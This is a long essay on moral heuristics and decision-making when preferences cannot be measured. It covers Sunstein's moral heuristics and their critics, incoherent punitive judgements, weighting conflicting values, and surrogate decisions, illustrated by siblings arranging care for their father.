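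Small differences between rules can add up when the rules are used many times. If a hospital's rule for sorting patients saves one life fewer per thousand patients than a better rule, a doctor would never notice, but over 100,000 patients, 100 more people die. A rule that is good enough for one family may therefore not be good enough for a health service, which can also spend much more time looking for a better one.

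The cues also have to fit the setting. Stenseke gives the example of predicting whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy. Of the eight possible weather sequences, any method gets all three days right in one sequence, two days right in three sequences, one day right in three sequences and no days right in one, so it is right half the time on average. A method can do better only if some sequences are more likely than others. Similarly, the rule "if he has fallen twice, someone should stay the night" is useful only where past falls predict later ones.

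People can test this, but it may take more cases than they have. Stenseke gives a standard result from learning theory. If people choose from N possible rules and find one that fits every case they have seen, the number of cases they need is about

n = (1/ε) ln(N/δ),

where ε is the error rate they will accept on new cases and δ is the chance they will accept of exceeding it. To be 95% sure that a rule errs in at most 10% of cases, people who started with eight candidate rules need 51 cases. With 1,000 candidates they need 100. The cases must also be a random sample of those the rule will face. A hospital can collect them, but a daughter may decide about a care home only once or twice in her life, so she has to borrow rules from people who have seen more. Even then, "error" has to mean something they can observe, such as a fall.

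A quick rule can be better than a full assessment when delay does harm. Stenseke and Balkenius (2022) give the examples of avoiding a collision and operating on a critically ill patient. Suppose a doctor can choose a treatment after 2 minutes using a quick rule that is right 80% of the time, or after 10 minutes using a full assessment that is right 98% of the time. The right treatment gives the patient a 70% chance of survival if it starts at 2 minutes, and the wrong one gives 20% whenever it starts. If each further minute of delay lowers the right treatment's survival rate by 5 percentage points, the patient has a 60% chance of surviving with the quick rule and about 30% with the full assessment. If each minute lowers it by only 1 point, the full assessment is slightly better, at about 61%. Urgency therefore supports a quick rule only when waiting does enough harm, and people in a hurry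 may not check whether it does.

L is lower when a mistake can be reversed. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the father will be unhappy in a care home, and that he loses 1 unit of well-being for each week he is unhappy. If his children try it for four weeks and keep his house, the expected loss is 1.2 units. If they sell the house first and he stays for three years, the expected loss is about 47 units. Being able to try the home first is therefore a good reason to spend less time choosing. But the children have to notice that he is unhappy, and he may not be able to tell them. The move could also set off a decline that bringing him home would not reverse.

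A heuristic is safer when people can recognise its exceptions. Suppose a rule loses 1 unit in ordinary cases and 500 in one case out of every hundred, so that its average loss is about 6. If a warning sign reveals nine out of ten of the bad cases, and people then stop and find the right answer, the average loss falls to about 1.5, before counting the effort of stopping. If the sign also appears in one ordinary case in twenty, and each stop uses up 10 units, stopping adds about 0.6. The total is then about 2.1, roughly a third of the original loss. A carer could follow "let him sleep" on most nights and call a doctor if he is confused in a new way. The sign has to be something the carer will notice. "Unless it would be wrong" doesn't qualify, because recognising that exception means answering the whole moral question.

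Averages may also not show how a rule's losses are distributed among people. A rule may satisfy qL < D by saving thousands of people a little time, even though it occasionally ruins someone's life. Someone who thinks that no number of small benefits can justify ruining a life would reject the inequality, or would limit the loss to any one person before applying it. Applying the inequality also requires at least rough estimates of q, L and D on a common scale, which is reasonable to expect for rescue budgets but doubtful for promises.

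### Consequences that nobody can foresee

For most acts, L includes effects that no one can trace. The siblings' choice of home changes who is on the road at visiting time, who meets whom and eventually which people are born. These effects may matter far more than anything the siblings discussed. In *Heuristics for Clueless Agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) ask how people can decide reasonably when they can't trace such effects. People who insist on including the long-term effects may be unable to choose, because their evidence doesn't favour either option. And if they had to investigate those effects before every ordinary decision, morality would be far too demanding.

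Thorstad and Mogensen distinguish a rational procedure from a rational act. They argue that people can reasonably decide by heuristics that simplify or leave out long-term effects, even though those effects may matter most. Whether this is reasonable depends on features of the problem, including how much effort the available procedures take and how well they work.

A rule can leave a large expected regret and still be the best available. Suppose one home is better by 1 unit in the ways the siblings can foresee, while the unforeseeable difference between the homes follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 100 units. If the siblings choose by the foreseeable effects, they pick the better home overall only 50.4% of the time, and their expected regret is about 39 units. Choosing the other home would raise it to about 40. The simple rule avoids that extra unit, and nobody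 could reduce the regret further without information about the distant future.

This defence depends on the unforeseeable effects being equally likely to be good or bad. Hilary Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, contrasts such cases with ones where people have real but conflicting reasons to expect long-term effects in particular directions. For example, saving children's lives may slow population growth or speed it up, and either could help or harm later generations. In cases like this, nobody is entitled to assume that the effects balance out. Thorstad and Mogensen can still say that a heuristic is a reasonable way to decide, since no one has a better procedure. But they can't defend it by claiming that its regret is low, or even as low as possible, because nobody can estimate the regret.

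How much people may leave out also depends on the decision. Siblings choosing a care home can reasonably ignore the next thousand years, but a government deciding where to bury nuclear waste can't, because the long-term effects are the main reason it has to choose carefully, and it can study some of them, such as a leak into groundwater.

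## How moral heuristics and divided judgements go wrong

People can often recognise a heuristic's exceptions, which makes it safer to use. Most people who believe in keeping promises also know that a parent may cancel a long-standing engagement if their child is in hospital. But the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 2005 that people often keep applying a moral rule when the reasons for it no longer apply, without noticing. Dividing a problem causes further mistakes, because judgements that each look sensible can together produce a result nobody would have chosen.

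### Rules that outlast their reasons

Sunstein argues that much of everyday morality consists of simple rules that people have generalised from cases where they work well. "Do not knowingly cause a death" is excellent advice for someone playing a sport or clearing a garden. People go wrong when they treat such a rule as a principle that needs no further reason. The rule then seems to apply just as obviously in cases where the original reasons for it are absent, and anyone who declines to apply it seems heartless.

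A heuristic's answer can still feel right after someone learns that it's wrong. In one experiment, people read about Linda, a bright philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination and had joined antinuclear demonstrations. Many judged her more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew the right answer, but said that a little man in his head kept shouting at him to read the description again. Sunstein thinks this pull is even stronger in moral questions. He still thinks moral heuristics may well work better than any realistic alternative, so he doesn't conclude that people should give them up.

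His heuristics are also unusually specific. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy*, a commentary on his argument, contrasts them with habits of mind that people might use for every purpose. He proposes separate rules about betrayal, risk and "playing God", so each can be examined on its own.

His example about betrayal comes from a 2003 study by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff. Participants chose between two cars at the same price. In a serious accident, drivers of the first car had a 2% chance of dying from the impact. Drivers of the second had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag itself would kill them. More than two-thirds chose the first car, which nearly doubled their risk of death. People preferred a 1.01% risk to a 2% risk when no safety device was to blame, so the participants hadn't misunderstood the numbers.

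Sunstein suggests that the participants were following the rule "punish betrayals of trust, and do not reward them". This rule makes sense for a babysitter who steals from the family, but an airbag cannot betray anyone. Similar studies by Koehler and Gershoff extend the result to vaccines and smoke alarms, but they are not independent replications. Sunstein also admits that because the participants were choosing for themselves, they may have been expressing a taste rather than a moral judgement.

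Sunstein's second example is a car company that decides against a safety improvement because it would cost $100 million and save only four lives. That is $25 million per life, and the company's limit is $10 million. He cites work by Kip Viscusi and Philip Tetlock showing that people punish companies for this kind of calculation, even when the company puts a high value on life. They are more lenient towards a company that takes a risk without working out how many people will die. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* adds that the calculation makes hidden deaths visible, so the people who do it can seem callous even if they are trying to minimize deaths.

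To isolate the effect, Sunstein imagined two companies with ten million customers each. One knows that its product will kill ten of them. The other knows that its product gives each customer a one-in-a-million chance of dying. Either could remove the danger for $100 million. Sunstein predicted that people would punish the first company more severely, but he had no data. The cases differ slightly because the second company might kill eight people or thirteen. But if the risks are independent, the chance that it kills nobody is less than one in 20,000, so it could hardly claim to have hoped that nobody would die.

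People may have a better reason for their anger than Sunstein allows. The company keeps the money it saves, while its customers run the risk. He sets aside cases in which the rich gain and the poor lose, but customers of any income could object to that. But this objection would justify punishing both companies, and wouldn't explain why the one that calculated the costs and benefits deserves a harsher punishment.

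The third example is the distinction between acts and omissions. Many people would leave a child exposed to a disease rather than accept a smaller risk from a vaccine. Many also accept that a doctor may withdraw life-sustaining equipment at a patient's request but find a lethal injection abhorrent. Sunstein thinks these reactions overextend a sound rule. Someone who kills usually wants the victim dead and makes sure of it, while a bystander who fails to help may not want the victim to die. Sunstein sees no moral difference when the motives and results are the same.

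This pattern has held up better than most. In 2020 Jamison, Yay and Feldman repeated a 1991 experiment and again found that people judged harmful acts more harshly than harmful omissions. Its cause outside the laboratory is less clear. The psychologist Christopher Anderson points out that an act usually also changes the status quo, interferes with nature and causes harm more directly, and that people sometimes prefer acting to doing nothing. A replication also can't show that people are wrong to draw this distinction.

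### Whether anyone can show a moral mistake

Researchers who study factual judgement can check people's answers against a correct one. For example, people guess that a few pages of a novel contain more words ending in "ing" than words with "n" as the second-last letter, which is impossible because every word ending in "ing" has "n" as its second-last letter. Julmi notes that the research that showed intuition to be biased used problems with an agreed solution. Moral problems seldom have one, especially if Gigerenzer is right that people can rarely identify the best act.

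The legal scholar Barbara Fried asks how anyone can tell a heuristic from a principle. A heuristic is a means to something else, so it fails when it doesn't serve that end, but a principle may be an end in itself. People will spend millions to rescue a small girl who has fallen down a well, but most of them would refuse to spend a tenth as much on safety measures that would save 100 lives. If the rescue is only a way of saving lives, they have made a mistake. But they may also believe that it is wrong to stand by while a particular person dies in front of them. Fried would call a belief a principle if people still hold it as an end in itself after examining it closely alongside their other principles. She expects some of Sunstein's examples to fail even this lenient test.

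Ulrike Hahn, John-Mark Frost and Greg Maio object that failing in some cases doesn't distinguish heuristics from other rules. Every legal rule eventually produces a bad result in some case, and lawyers respond by adding exceptions, then exceptions to the exceptions.

Sunstein replies that he can show mistakes without a complete moral theory. Some cases need almost no moral premises. Suppose a disease will kill 600 people unless the government acts. Most people prefer a programme that will certainly save 200 to one with a one-third chance of saving everybody. But if they hear instead that 400 people will die under the first programme, most prefer the gamble. The programmes haven't changed, so a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that something has gone wrong.

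For most of his other examples he relies on what he calls weak consequentialism, the view that the social consequences of the law matter, other things being equal, to what the law should be. People who accept it can count rights violations among the bad consequences, and they needn't try to maximise anything.

In the airbag study, about 200 of every 10,000 drivers who have serious accidents in the first car will die. In the second car, about 101 will die, one of them because of the airbag. Anyone who accepts the modest premise that fewer deaths are better, other things being equal, has a reason to prefer the second car.

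Koehler and Gershoff answer that other things aren't equal, because an airbag that kills a driver also damages the family's trust in manufacturers and safety agencies and makes people feel less secure. This is a fair point, but it justifies preferring the first car only for someone who thinks one death caused by an airbag is at least as bad as 100 deaths from impact. Few people would say that about strangers, so most of those who chose the first car could probably recognise their choice as a mistake by their own standards. But someone who did give betrayal that much weight would be consistent, and no proof like the one about Linda could refute them.

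Sunstein's premise gives him a much weaker argument against the distinction between acts and omissions. A patient dies whether the doctor switches off a ventilator or gives a lethal injection. People who object only to the injection can agree that consequences matter but think that how the death came about matters too. To show that they are mistaken, Sunstein needs the much stronger claim that nothing else matters when motives and results are the same. The legal scholar Matthew Adler notices a similar gap in the examples about risk and punishment. They show mistakes only if consequences are important enough to override other moral considerations, which is more controversial than the claim that consequences are relevant.

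The psychologist Jonathan Baron, a utilitarian, thinks Sunstein concedes too much. In Baron's view, the standard for judging intuitions shouldn't depend on intuition or on how many people accept it. He advises people who aren't utilitarians to correct the heuristics that make consequences worse if they want policies with better consequences. This advice is useful to people who share that aim, but it gives others no reason to think they have made an error.

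David Pizarro and Eric Uhlmann suggest that a moral judgement is mistaken if it was influenced by something the person who made it considers irrelevant. In one study, participants blamed a murderer less if he tripped and accidentally stabbed his victim while trying to kill him than if his plan worked. When the researchers asked for their most rational response, participants blamed both murderers equally. This standard can't settle whether lethal injections are wrong, but people can use it to find many errors without choosing a moral theory.

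Philosophers often test theories against strange cases, such as Martians who will destroy the world unless someone tortures a child. Sunstein also thinks intuitions are least reliable there, because the cases remove the circumstances in which the rules make sense. *Heuristics, Biases, and Philosophy* compares building a moral theory on such intuitions with founding mathematics on people's hunches about numbers. John Mikhail, a legal scholar who studies moral cognition, replies that scientists use artificial stimuli all the time to find out how the mind works. He is right, but that doesn't make people's verdicts on such cases correct. Still, Sunstein can't dismiss intuition altogether, since people presumably accept weak consequentialism partly because it seems true to them.

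### Writing the exceptions down

People can guard against an overextended rule by agreeing on its exceptions in advance. A safety regulator could apply "punish betrayals of trust" only to people and organisations, and judge devices by comparing total deaths with and without them. A clinic could show parents the risk of a vaccine beside the risk of the disease. Exceptions like these are easy to apply because they depend on facts people can look up.

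Exceptions to a moral rule also give people excuses to break it. A carmaker allowed to defend itself with a cost-benefit analysis has a reason to produce one that makes a cheap repair look expensive. Sunstein himself thinks a society probably does better if most people firmly believe they must not kill an innocent person to save others, because judgements about what is necessary tend to be unreliable and self-serving. People who weigh each case may make more mistakes than people who follow a firm rule, even though the rule is sometimes wrong.

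People may also refuse to use an exception they have agreed to. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt interviewed several hundred people about harmless violations of taboos, such as the one involving the brother and sister. He never heard anyone say that the facts had shown their gut feeling to be mistaken. They looked for new reasons instead. Agreeing on exceptions before a case arises is therefore better, because nobody yet has a verdict to defend.

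### Cases judged one at a time

A person can apply a sensible rule to every case and still make judgements that don't make sense together. Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001), in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, tested this with 1,035 jury-eligible people in Texas. Each participant read about a company that had caused either a physical injury or a financial loss and decided how severely to punish it, then compared it with a case of the other kind. One pair consisted of a case in which a child needed hospital treatment after a safety cap failed and a case in which a company sold repainted cars as new. Every company made profits of about $150 million a year and had already been told to pay $500,000 in compensation.

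The median punishment in the injury cases, averaged over three cases, was $1 million when participants judged them alone and $2.25 million when they compared them with financial cases. The punishments for financial harm didn't change significantly. The researchers found the same pattern when they asked how much people would pay towards good causes. People offered more money to address threats to human health when they considered them beside threats to animals or coral reefs than when they considered them alone.

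The researchers explain this by people's tendency to compare things within a category. Most people would call an eagle large and a cabin small, because they compare the eagle with other birds and the cabin with other buildings. This does no harm in conversation, but participants also seemed to judge the repainted cars against other frauds and the child's injury against other injuries. They then expressed both judgements in dollars, which are supposed to mean the same in every category.

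A single case can't deserve both $1 million and $2.25 million, so at least one of the figures is wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. Sunstein and colleagues think that comparison improves judgement because it reminds people of a difference they care about, that injuries are worse than financial losses. They also cite evidence that two things seem more different when people compare the more prominent one with the less prominent one than when they do the reverse. That could explain why the comparison raised the punishments for injuries but left those for financial harm about the same.

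Converting a moral judgement into money causes a separate problem. In earlier work, the researchers found that a simple formula predicted the punishments for 28 cases quite accurately:

punishment in dollars = outrageousness of the conduct × severity of the harm × conversion factor.

People largely agreed about the conduct and the harm, at least within one kind of case. They disagreed about the conversion factor, the number of dollars that a given amount of outrage is worth, because they couldn't derive it from their moral views. The invented figures below show what can happen when two juries disagree only about this factor.

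| Case | Outrageousness | Severity | Dollars per point | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse case, first jury | 4 | 5 | $50,000 | $1 million |
| Milder case, second jury | 3 | 4 | $250,000 | $3 million |

Both juries would say the first case is worse, yet the company in the second case pays three times as much. Discussion doesn't solve this, as mock juries that deliberated about the same case sometimes chose awards that differed by a factor of 100 or more.

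The siblings could make the same mistake when they score care homes. One home might score 9 out of 10 for its garden, judged against other gardens, and another 9 out of 10 for safety. If they add up the scores, an excellent garden counts as much as excellent safety. Scoring each part separately can keep a first impression from influencing every score, but it also hides how much each part matters compared with the others. The siblings can still score the parts separately if they then compare them by asking whether they would accept an ordinary garden instead of an excellent one to raise safety from ordinary to excellent.

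Joint comparison takes them an extra conversation, but it would be much harder for a court. Jurors can't read every past case, and any short list would be somewhat arbitrary. A lawyer could also choose comparisons that make the defendant look better or worse. For these reasons, Sunstein and colleagues don't recommend showing other cases to juries. They would instead give judges more power to raise or lower awards, provided that judges must explicitly compare different kinds of harm. This would weaken the jury, and judges may have biases of their own.

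### When nobody answers for the whole

Dividing a problem among several people makes a bad pattern harder to notice and correct. Sunstein and colleagues compared the maximum penalties that American agencies could impose at the time. The maximum was $7,000 for a serious breach of workplace safety rules and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. Within each area the penalties were sensible, with higher fines for worse offences. The researchers doubt that the public would have supported both sets of penalties if it had seen them side by side.

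These figures are weaker evidence about psychology than the experiment is. They are legal maximums, and agencies may have enforced some of them more strictly than others. The researchers also think political pressure largely explains the low penalties for employers. But as far as the researchers knew, nobody had looked at the penalties together and asked whether they made sense.

This happened easily because different departments enforced the rules, different committees of Congress supervised them, and no one was responsible for how the penalties in different areas related to each other. Each official could defend the penalties in their own area. An official who worried about the penalties in another area risked complaints about interfering, or even a ruling that the decision was unlawful. Judges had to apply the statutes as they stood.

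A division of labour can also be a good reason to ignore some consequences. In experiments on harm from vaccines and birth control pills, most people, including a group of judges, set the same penalty whether it would lead the company to make a safer product or to withdraw the product and leave less safe ones on the market. Sunstein thinks their outrage misled them. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson replies that a court's job is to decide what this defendant deserves, and that jurors rarely have the information to predict how a penalty will affect a market. Legislatures and agencies can investigate those effects, and can protect careful vaccine makers from lawsuits if necessary. Her defence is convincing as long as the legislature does its part. If it assumes that the courts are handling the problem, both can do their assigned jobs and still leave the public worse protected.

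The same thing can happen in a family. Suppose a hospital doctor agrees that the widower can go home as long as someone is with him at night. The care agency arranges four visits a day. The council approves the funding because the daughter lives there, and she takes a late shift because she thinks the agency covers the nights. He gets up at two in the morning, alone, and falls. Each of them did their own task reasonably well, but nobody made sure that someone would be with him at night. If people judge omissions leniently, each of them will find this one easy to excuse.

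Someone may still be to blame. The doctor set a condition and could have asked who would meet it. Whoever divided the work is also well placed to see what the division leaves out, and can reasonably be expected to check. But it is much better to give somebody the job beforehand than to assign blame after the fall.

Sunstein and colleagues propose a commission that would publish all penalties together, correct the worst anomalies and perhaps issue binding guidelines. This would take time and money, and it would concentrate power. Interest groups could pressure one commission instead of many agencies, and a biased commission could produce penalties that were consistent but unjust. They accept that some incoherence may be worth tolerating to avoid these risks.

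A review can also produce odd results. Texas values dead or injured wildlife by scoring each species from 0 to 3 on eight criteria, including scarcity, beauty and ecological role. Officials total the scores, adjust the result for public demand, and add $500 for threatened species or $1,000 for endangered ones. In the list that Sunstein and colleagues quote, a loggerhead turtle is worth $1,050.50, a striped skunk $15.50 and an elk $1. A published list at least lets anyone see that the elk is valued below the skunk and ask why.

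The widower's family needs only one person to read the whole plan and go through an ordinary day and night hour by hour, asking who is in the house. That would probably have shown, before he came home, that no one would be with him at night. His daughter is the obvious person to do this, but it would add to her work.

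## Choosing when moral preferences cannot be measured

The care plan shows the daughter that nobody is with her father at night, but not how much he would mind moving or how that compares with her own need for sleep. The siblings have been scoring and ranking such things as if the information existed and they only had to collect it. It may be unavailable for four reasons: nobody can ask the person, the person's answers are unstable, different people's preferences have no common scale, or the values themselves may be impossible to compare.

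### Why the information is missing

Nobody can ask the widower what he would choose with the judgement he used to have. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital also lack the capacity to decide when a key medical decision is due. More information about such a person, such as old letters or what he chose for his own parents, can help only if he had formed a preference. The widower may never have considered whether he would rather have a stranger in the house at night or share a corridor with twenty other residents.

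People who can answer don't always give the same answer twice. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to decide which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Participants judged 60 pairs in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their features in a different order. When nearly everyone agreed about a pair, participants in the second study made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. On the controversial pairs, participants changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average.

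In one controversial pair, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependant. Patient B would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependants. They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. The group split 53% to 47%, and the average participant made their usual choice 86% of the time. This is far from random, since tossing a coin each time would score about 59% over twenty showings (the measure counts whichever answer came up more often). But participants changed their answers more on the pairs they found difficult, which are the ones where a doctor would most want to know what people think.

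If someone leans one way but wavers at random, asking again helps. The majority of three independent answers from a person who is 86% consistent will match their usual answer about 95% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the questions change what the person thinks. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) describes interviews in which two participants changed their minds about whether dependants should matter when asked for their reasons. Another, while considering a particular pair of patients, began to treat working hours as a sign of how good a patient's life would be after the transplant. The interviews helped form these new opinions, which may well be better than the original ones.

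Asking more questions can also fail if the questioner has the wrong idea of how people decide. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this with simulated people, each of whom had a hidden scoring function and preferred the patient with the higher score. The paper compared asking about random pairs of patients with active learning, which uses earlier answers to pick the most informative next pair. Active learning often needed fewer questions. But when a simulated person's preferences changed drastically partway through and the patients had many features, active learning did no better than random questions, and sometimes worse, because it still relied on answers from before the change.

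In another test, the simulated person decided by a short series of checks, while the program assumed a weighted sum. The program could find only the closest weighted sum, and its predictions stayed relatively poor. Keswani and colleagues also found that active learning can work when preferences are only slightly unstable and the assumed form of the decision rule is roughly right. These simulations show how instability would affect such methods, but they don't measure how unstable real people's preferences are.

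Even when people give stable answers, it is hard to compare the strength of one person's preferences with another's. Suppose the daughter rates keeping her father at home 2 out of 10 and moving him 8, while the son rates keeping him at home 7 and moving him 4. If their ratings are added, moving him wins 12 to 9. If the son's ratings counted double, the options would tie at 16, and if they counted triple, keeping him at home would win 23 to 20. The son would make the same choices in all three cases, so nobody can find the right multiplier by watching what he chooses. The economist Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that nobody could compare two people's satisfactions by observation. John Harsanyi replied that people make such comparisons by imagining themselves in someone else's position with that person's tastes.

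Harsanyi seems right that rough comparisons between people are possible. Anyone can tell that a man with a kidney stone is suffering more than a man with a slight headache. But to say exactly how many times more, we have to assume something about how one person's feelings correspond to another's, and we could not derive that assumption from more records of what each person chose.

Even one person may be unable to rank two options because the values involved are too different. Suppose the daughter thinks staying at home is neither better nor worse for her father than a certain care home. If she considered the two equal, a slightly nicer garden would make the care home better in her view. If it doesn't, she doesn't consider them equal. She may be unsure, in which case more facts about the home could settle the matter, or she may already know everything relevant and still be unable to rank them.

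The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they aren't equal. She calls such options "on a par", and her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart is plainly more creative than a very bad sculptor. Chang then imagines a series of slightly better sculptors, ending with Michelangelo. She doubts that any one small improvement could make a comparable pair incomparable, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. Other philosophers think that such pairs are incomparable, or that "better" is too vague to apply. On any of these views, a heuristic has no single best answer to approximate, although it can still help someone avoid an option that is clearly worse.

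Bernard Williams thought that utilitarians had underestimated these problems. In a passage that Dennett quotes, he complained that the information they need about people's preferences is "not only largely unavailable, but shrouded in conceptual difficulty". The preferences of a father nobody can ask are unavailable, though more data would sometimes help in such cases. The conceptual difficulty is greatest in comparisons between people and between unlike values, where data alone won't help. Williams accused utilitarians of treating all of this as a technical problem because they find even a technical problem they can't solve less alarming than moral unclarity.

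Utilitarians can reply that their criterion doesn't require anyone to measure preferences before acting. This answers the complaint that the information is hard to get, but not the complaint that there may be no fact about whose preference is stronger, in which case the criterion wouldn't determine which act is right. Contractualists and deontologists have a similar problem, since they may also have to guess what the father would have agreed to.

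### The argument from missing preferences

The lack of this information suggests a further argument for heuristics:

1. To weigh conflicting values exactly, people need to know how much each one counts.
2. In many moral decisions, they can't find this out.
3. Some rules for choosing need less information.
4. So people should use one of those rules.

Like the argument from limited time and information, this argument doesn't show that any particular rule is good. Even the rule "choose the care home whose name comes first in the alphabet" needs no information about preferences. The best reason to trust a rule would be that it gives the same answer whatever the missing weights turn out to be.

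Suppose the siblings care about how many days in ten are good ones for their father and how many evenings in ten the daughter has free. Arrangement X gives 8 good days and 2 free evenings, Y gives 5 and 5, and Z gives 4 and 4. If w is the weight of a good day and 1 − w the weight of a free evening, then

V(X) = 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w, V(Y) = 5, V(Z) = 4.

Y is better than Z for any w, because it is better on both values. X is better than Y only if 2 + 6w > 5, which means w must be more than one half. The siblings therefore don't need to measure w. If they agree that a good day for him counts for more than a free evening for her, they should choose X, and if they think it counts for less, Y.

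Ranking the values by importance doesn't always settle the choice. With more than two values, it does so if one option scores at least as high as the other on the most important value, on the total of the top two, on the total of the top three, and so on. Suppose the siblings add a third and least important value, the son's savings, on which X scores 3 and Y scores 5. The running totals are then 8, 10 and 13 for X, and 5, 10 and 15 for Y. X is ahead on the most important value and Y is ahead on the total of all three, so the ranking no longer decides between them. Lexicographic choice would still pick X, but the ranking alone doesn't justify that.

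### Why equal weights are not neutral

People who don't know what weights to use often make them equal, which seems to avoid favouring anyone. In the example with two values, X and Y then tie at 5. But if the son counts the daughter's free evenings in every twenty instead of every ten, every score on that value doubles, though nobody's life has changed.

| Arrangement | Good days in ten | Free evenings in ten | Average | Free evenings in twenty | New average |
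|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 8 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Y | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| Z | 4 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |

Equal weights now favour Y, but this result depends on the units somebody chose, because equal weights make one unit of each value worth the same. Treating every possible w as equally likely has the same problem, since the average weight is then one half and the results are the same as in the table.

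The units also affect what it means to rank the values. With evenings counted in twenties, X beats Y only if w is more than two thirds. The siblings can avoid the confusion by asking whether they would give up three of their father's good days in every ten so that the daughter could have three more free evenings in every ten. The answer doesn't depend on how anyone counts evenings.

A common fix is to rescale each set of scores so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. X then scores 1 and 0, Y scores 0.25 and 1, and Z scores 0 and about 0.67. Y wins, with an average of 0.625 against 0.5 for X. But this result depends on including Z, which none of the siblings would choose. If they cross out Z first, X scores 1 and 0, Y scores 0 and 1, and the two tie again.

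The siblings could instead fix the ends of each scale in advance, with 0 for no good days and 1 for only good days, and likewise for evenings. Equal weights would then mean that going from no good days to only good days matters as much as the same change in evenings. That is at least a clear moral claim, which the siblings can accept or reject. Dawes's results on equal weights don't support it, because they concern predictions.

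### Ranges, votes, lotteries and delay

The siblings could measure only what would change their decision. In the example, this takes one question about three good days and three free evenings. They could ask it on different days and in different words to see whether the answers stay the same. This is usually better than trying to measure everything, but it may not settle the comparison between people, because the daughter would be weighing her own evenings against her father's days. If the son disagrees with her, a more precise answer from either of them won't show who is right.

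They could also agree on a range of weights. If they think w is between 0.55 and 0.7, X wins throughout the range. If they can only agree on 0.4 to 0.6, the value of X runs from 4.4 to 5.6, so it could be better or worse than Y. They can still rule out Z, and ruling out options would be useful if they had thirty arrangements to consider. But people who already favour X might narrow the range until X wins.

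When a range of weights leaves two options, people sometimes choose the one with the smaller possible regret. Here X and Y could each turn out worse than the other by as much as 0.6, so they tie. But if the siblings count evenings in twenties and convert the range to match, the range runs from about 0.57 to 0.75. The largest possible regret is then 0.86 for X and 0.75 for Y, so they would choose Y. The result of this rule can therefore also depend on the units, at least when the weights have to add up to one. A verdict that holds across the whole range doesn't depend on the units, provided the siblings convert the range along with the scores.

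Someone unsure which moral theory is true could compare options by majority vote, weighting each theory's ranking by their confidence in it. Suppose the daughter has 40% confidence in a theory that ranks her father's house first, a flat second and a care home last. She has 35% confidence in one that ranks the flat first, the care home second and the house last, and 25% in one that ranks the care home first, the house second and the flat last. The house then beats the flat by 65% to 35%, the flat beats the care home by 75% to 25%, and the care home beats the house by 60% to 40%. Whichever option she picks, another beats it by a majority.

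The philosopher William MacAskill has proposed using the Borda rule for theories that only rank options. With three options, each theory gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, multiplied here by the daughter's confidence in that theory. The flat gets 1.10, the house 1.05 and the care home 0.85, so she would choose the flat. But the rule leaves out how much is at stake. If two theories are held with equal confidence, one on which the choice hardly matters carries as much weight as one on which it would be a serious wrong. To correct for this, the daughter would need a common scale for the theories. The rule also requires her to put numbers on her confidence in each theory, which she may find as hard as weighing the values themselves.

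A fair procedure, such as drawing lots or taking turns, can settle a disagreement without weights. If the siblings have ruled out Z and still can't choose between X and Y, a coin toss gives each of them an equal chance of getting the arrangement they prefer. But they first need to know that no one has a much stronger claim than the others. If one patient needs a bed to survive and another would merely be more comfortable in it, drawing lots between them would be wrong, and nobody needs exact weights to see this. A procedure may also be fair only to the people it includes. The father has no vote, and his children's interests may conflict with his.

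They could also put off the decision, which makes sense if they expect to learn something. In a month they might find out whether the daughter's answers are stable, or whether her father settles with a night carer. Waiting won't restore his judgement or make unlike values comparable. It also means choosing to keep the present arrangement for now. If he falls one and a half times a year, each month at home carries about a 12% chance of another fall.

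### Whether heuristics hide the preferences

Critics can object that nobody chooses without weights. If the siblings choose Y because it "seems balanced", they have treated three free evenings as worth at least as much as three good days. Lexicographic choice and tallying imply weights too, as they did for the hospital bed. On this objection, the heuristic only makes the preference harder to see and argue with.

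The objection is right that the siblings can't excuse a choice by saying they had no weights, because anyone can work out which weights would support it. But choosing Y doesn't show that they believe in those weights. They might have chosen it because both found it acceptable, or because it was the easiest to reverse. A coin toss between X and Y doesn't favour either value, although it assumes that neither option is clearly better.

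Working out the implied weights is also useful. Suppose that after choosing Y, the siblings choose 9 good days with 1 free evening over 6 of each. In the same units, this requires w to be at least 5/8, but choosing Y required it to be at most 1/2. They may have changed their minds, or they may not think in weighted sums at all. Either way, they now have something definite to discuss. Their preferences stay hidden only if they refuse to do this arithmetic, or if they present the result to other people as though it involved no judgement.

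### Deciding for patients who cannot decide

When a patient can't decide and has left no instructions, doctors usually ask a surrogate, often a close relative. In many places the surrogate is supposed to use "substituted judgment", making the choice the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act accordingly. Research on how accurately others can predict a patient's choice is relevant only to the first part.

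Researchers can't ask patients who have already lost their judgement what they would want, so they test surrogates' predictions by giving imaginary cases to people who can still answer. In one study, participants imagined that a stroke had left them in a coma, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up. They said whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and a relative predicted their answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006) reviewed 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imaginary cases. Surrogates were right 68% of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them or had already discussed treatment with them.

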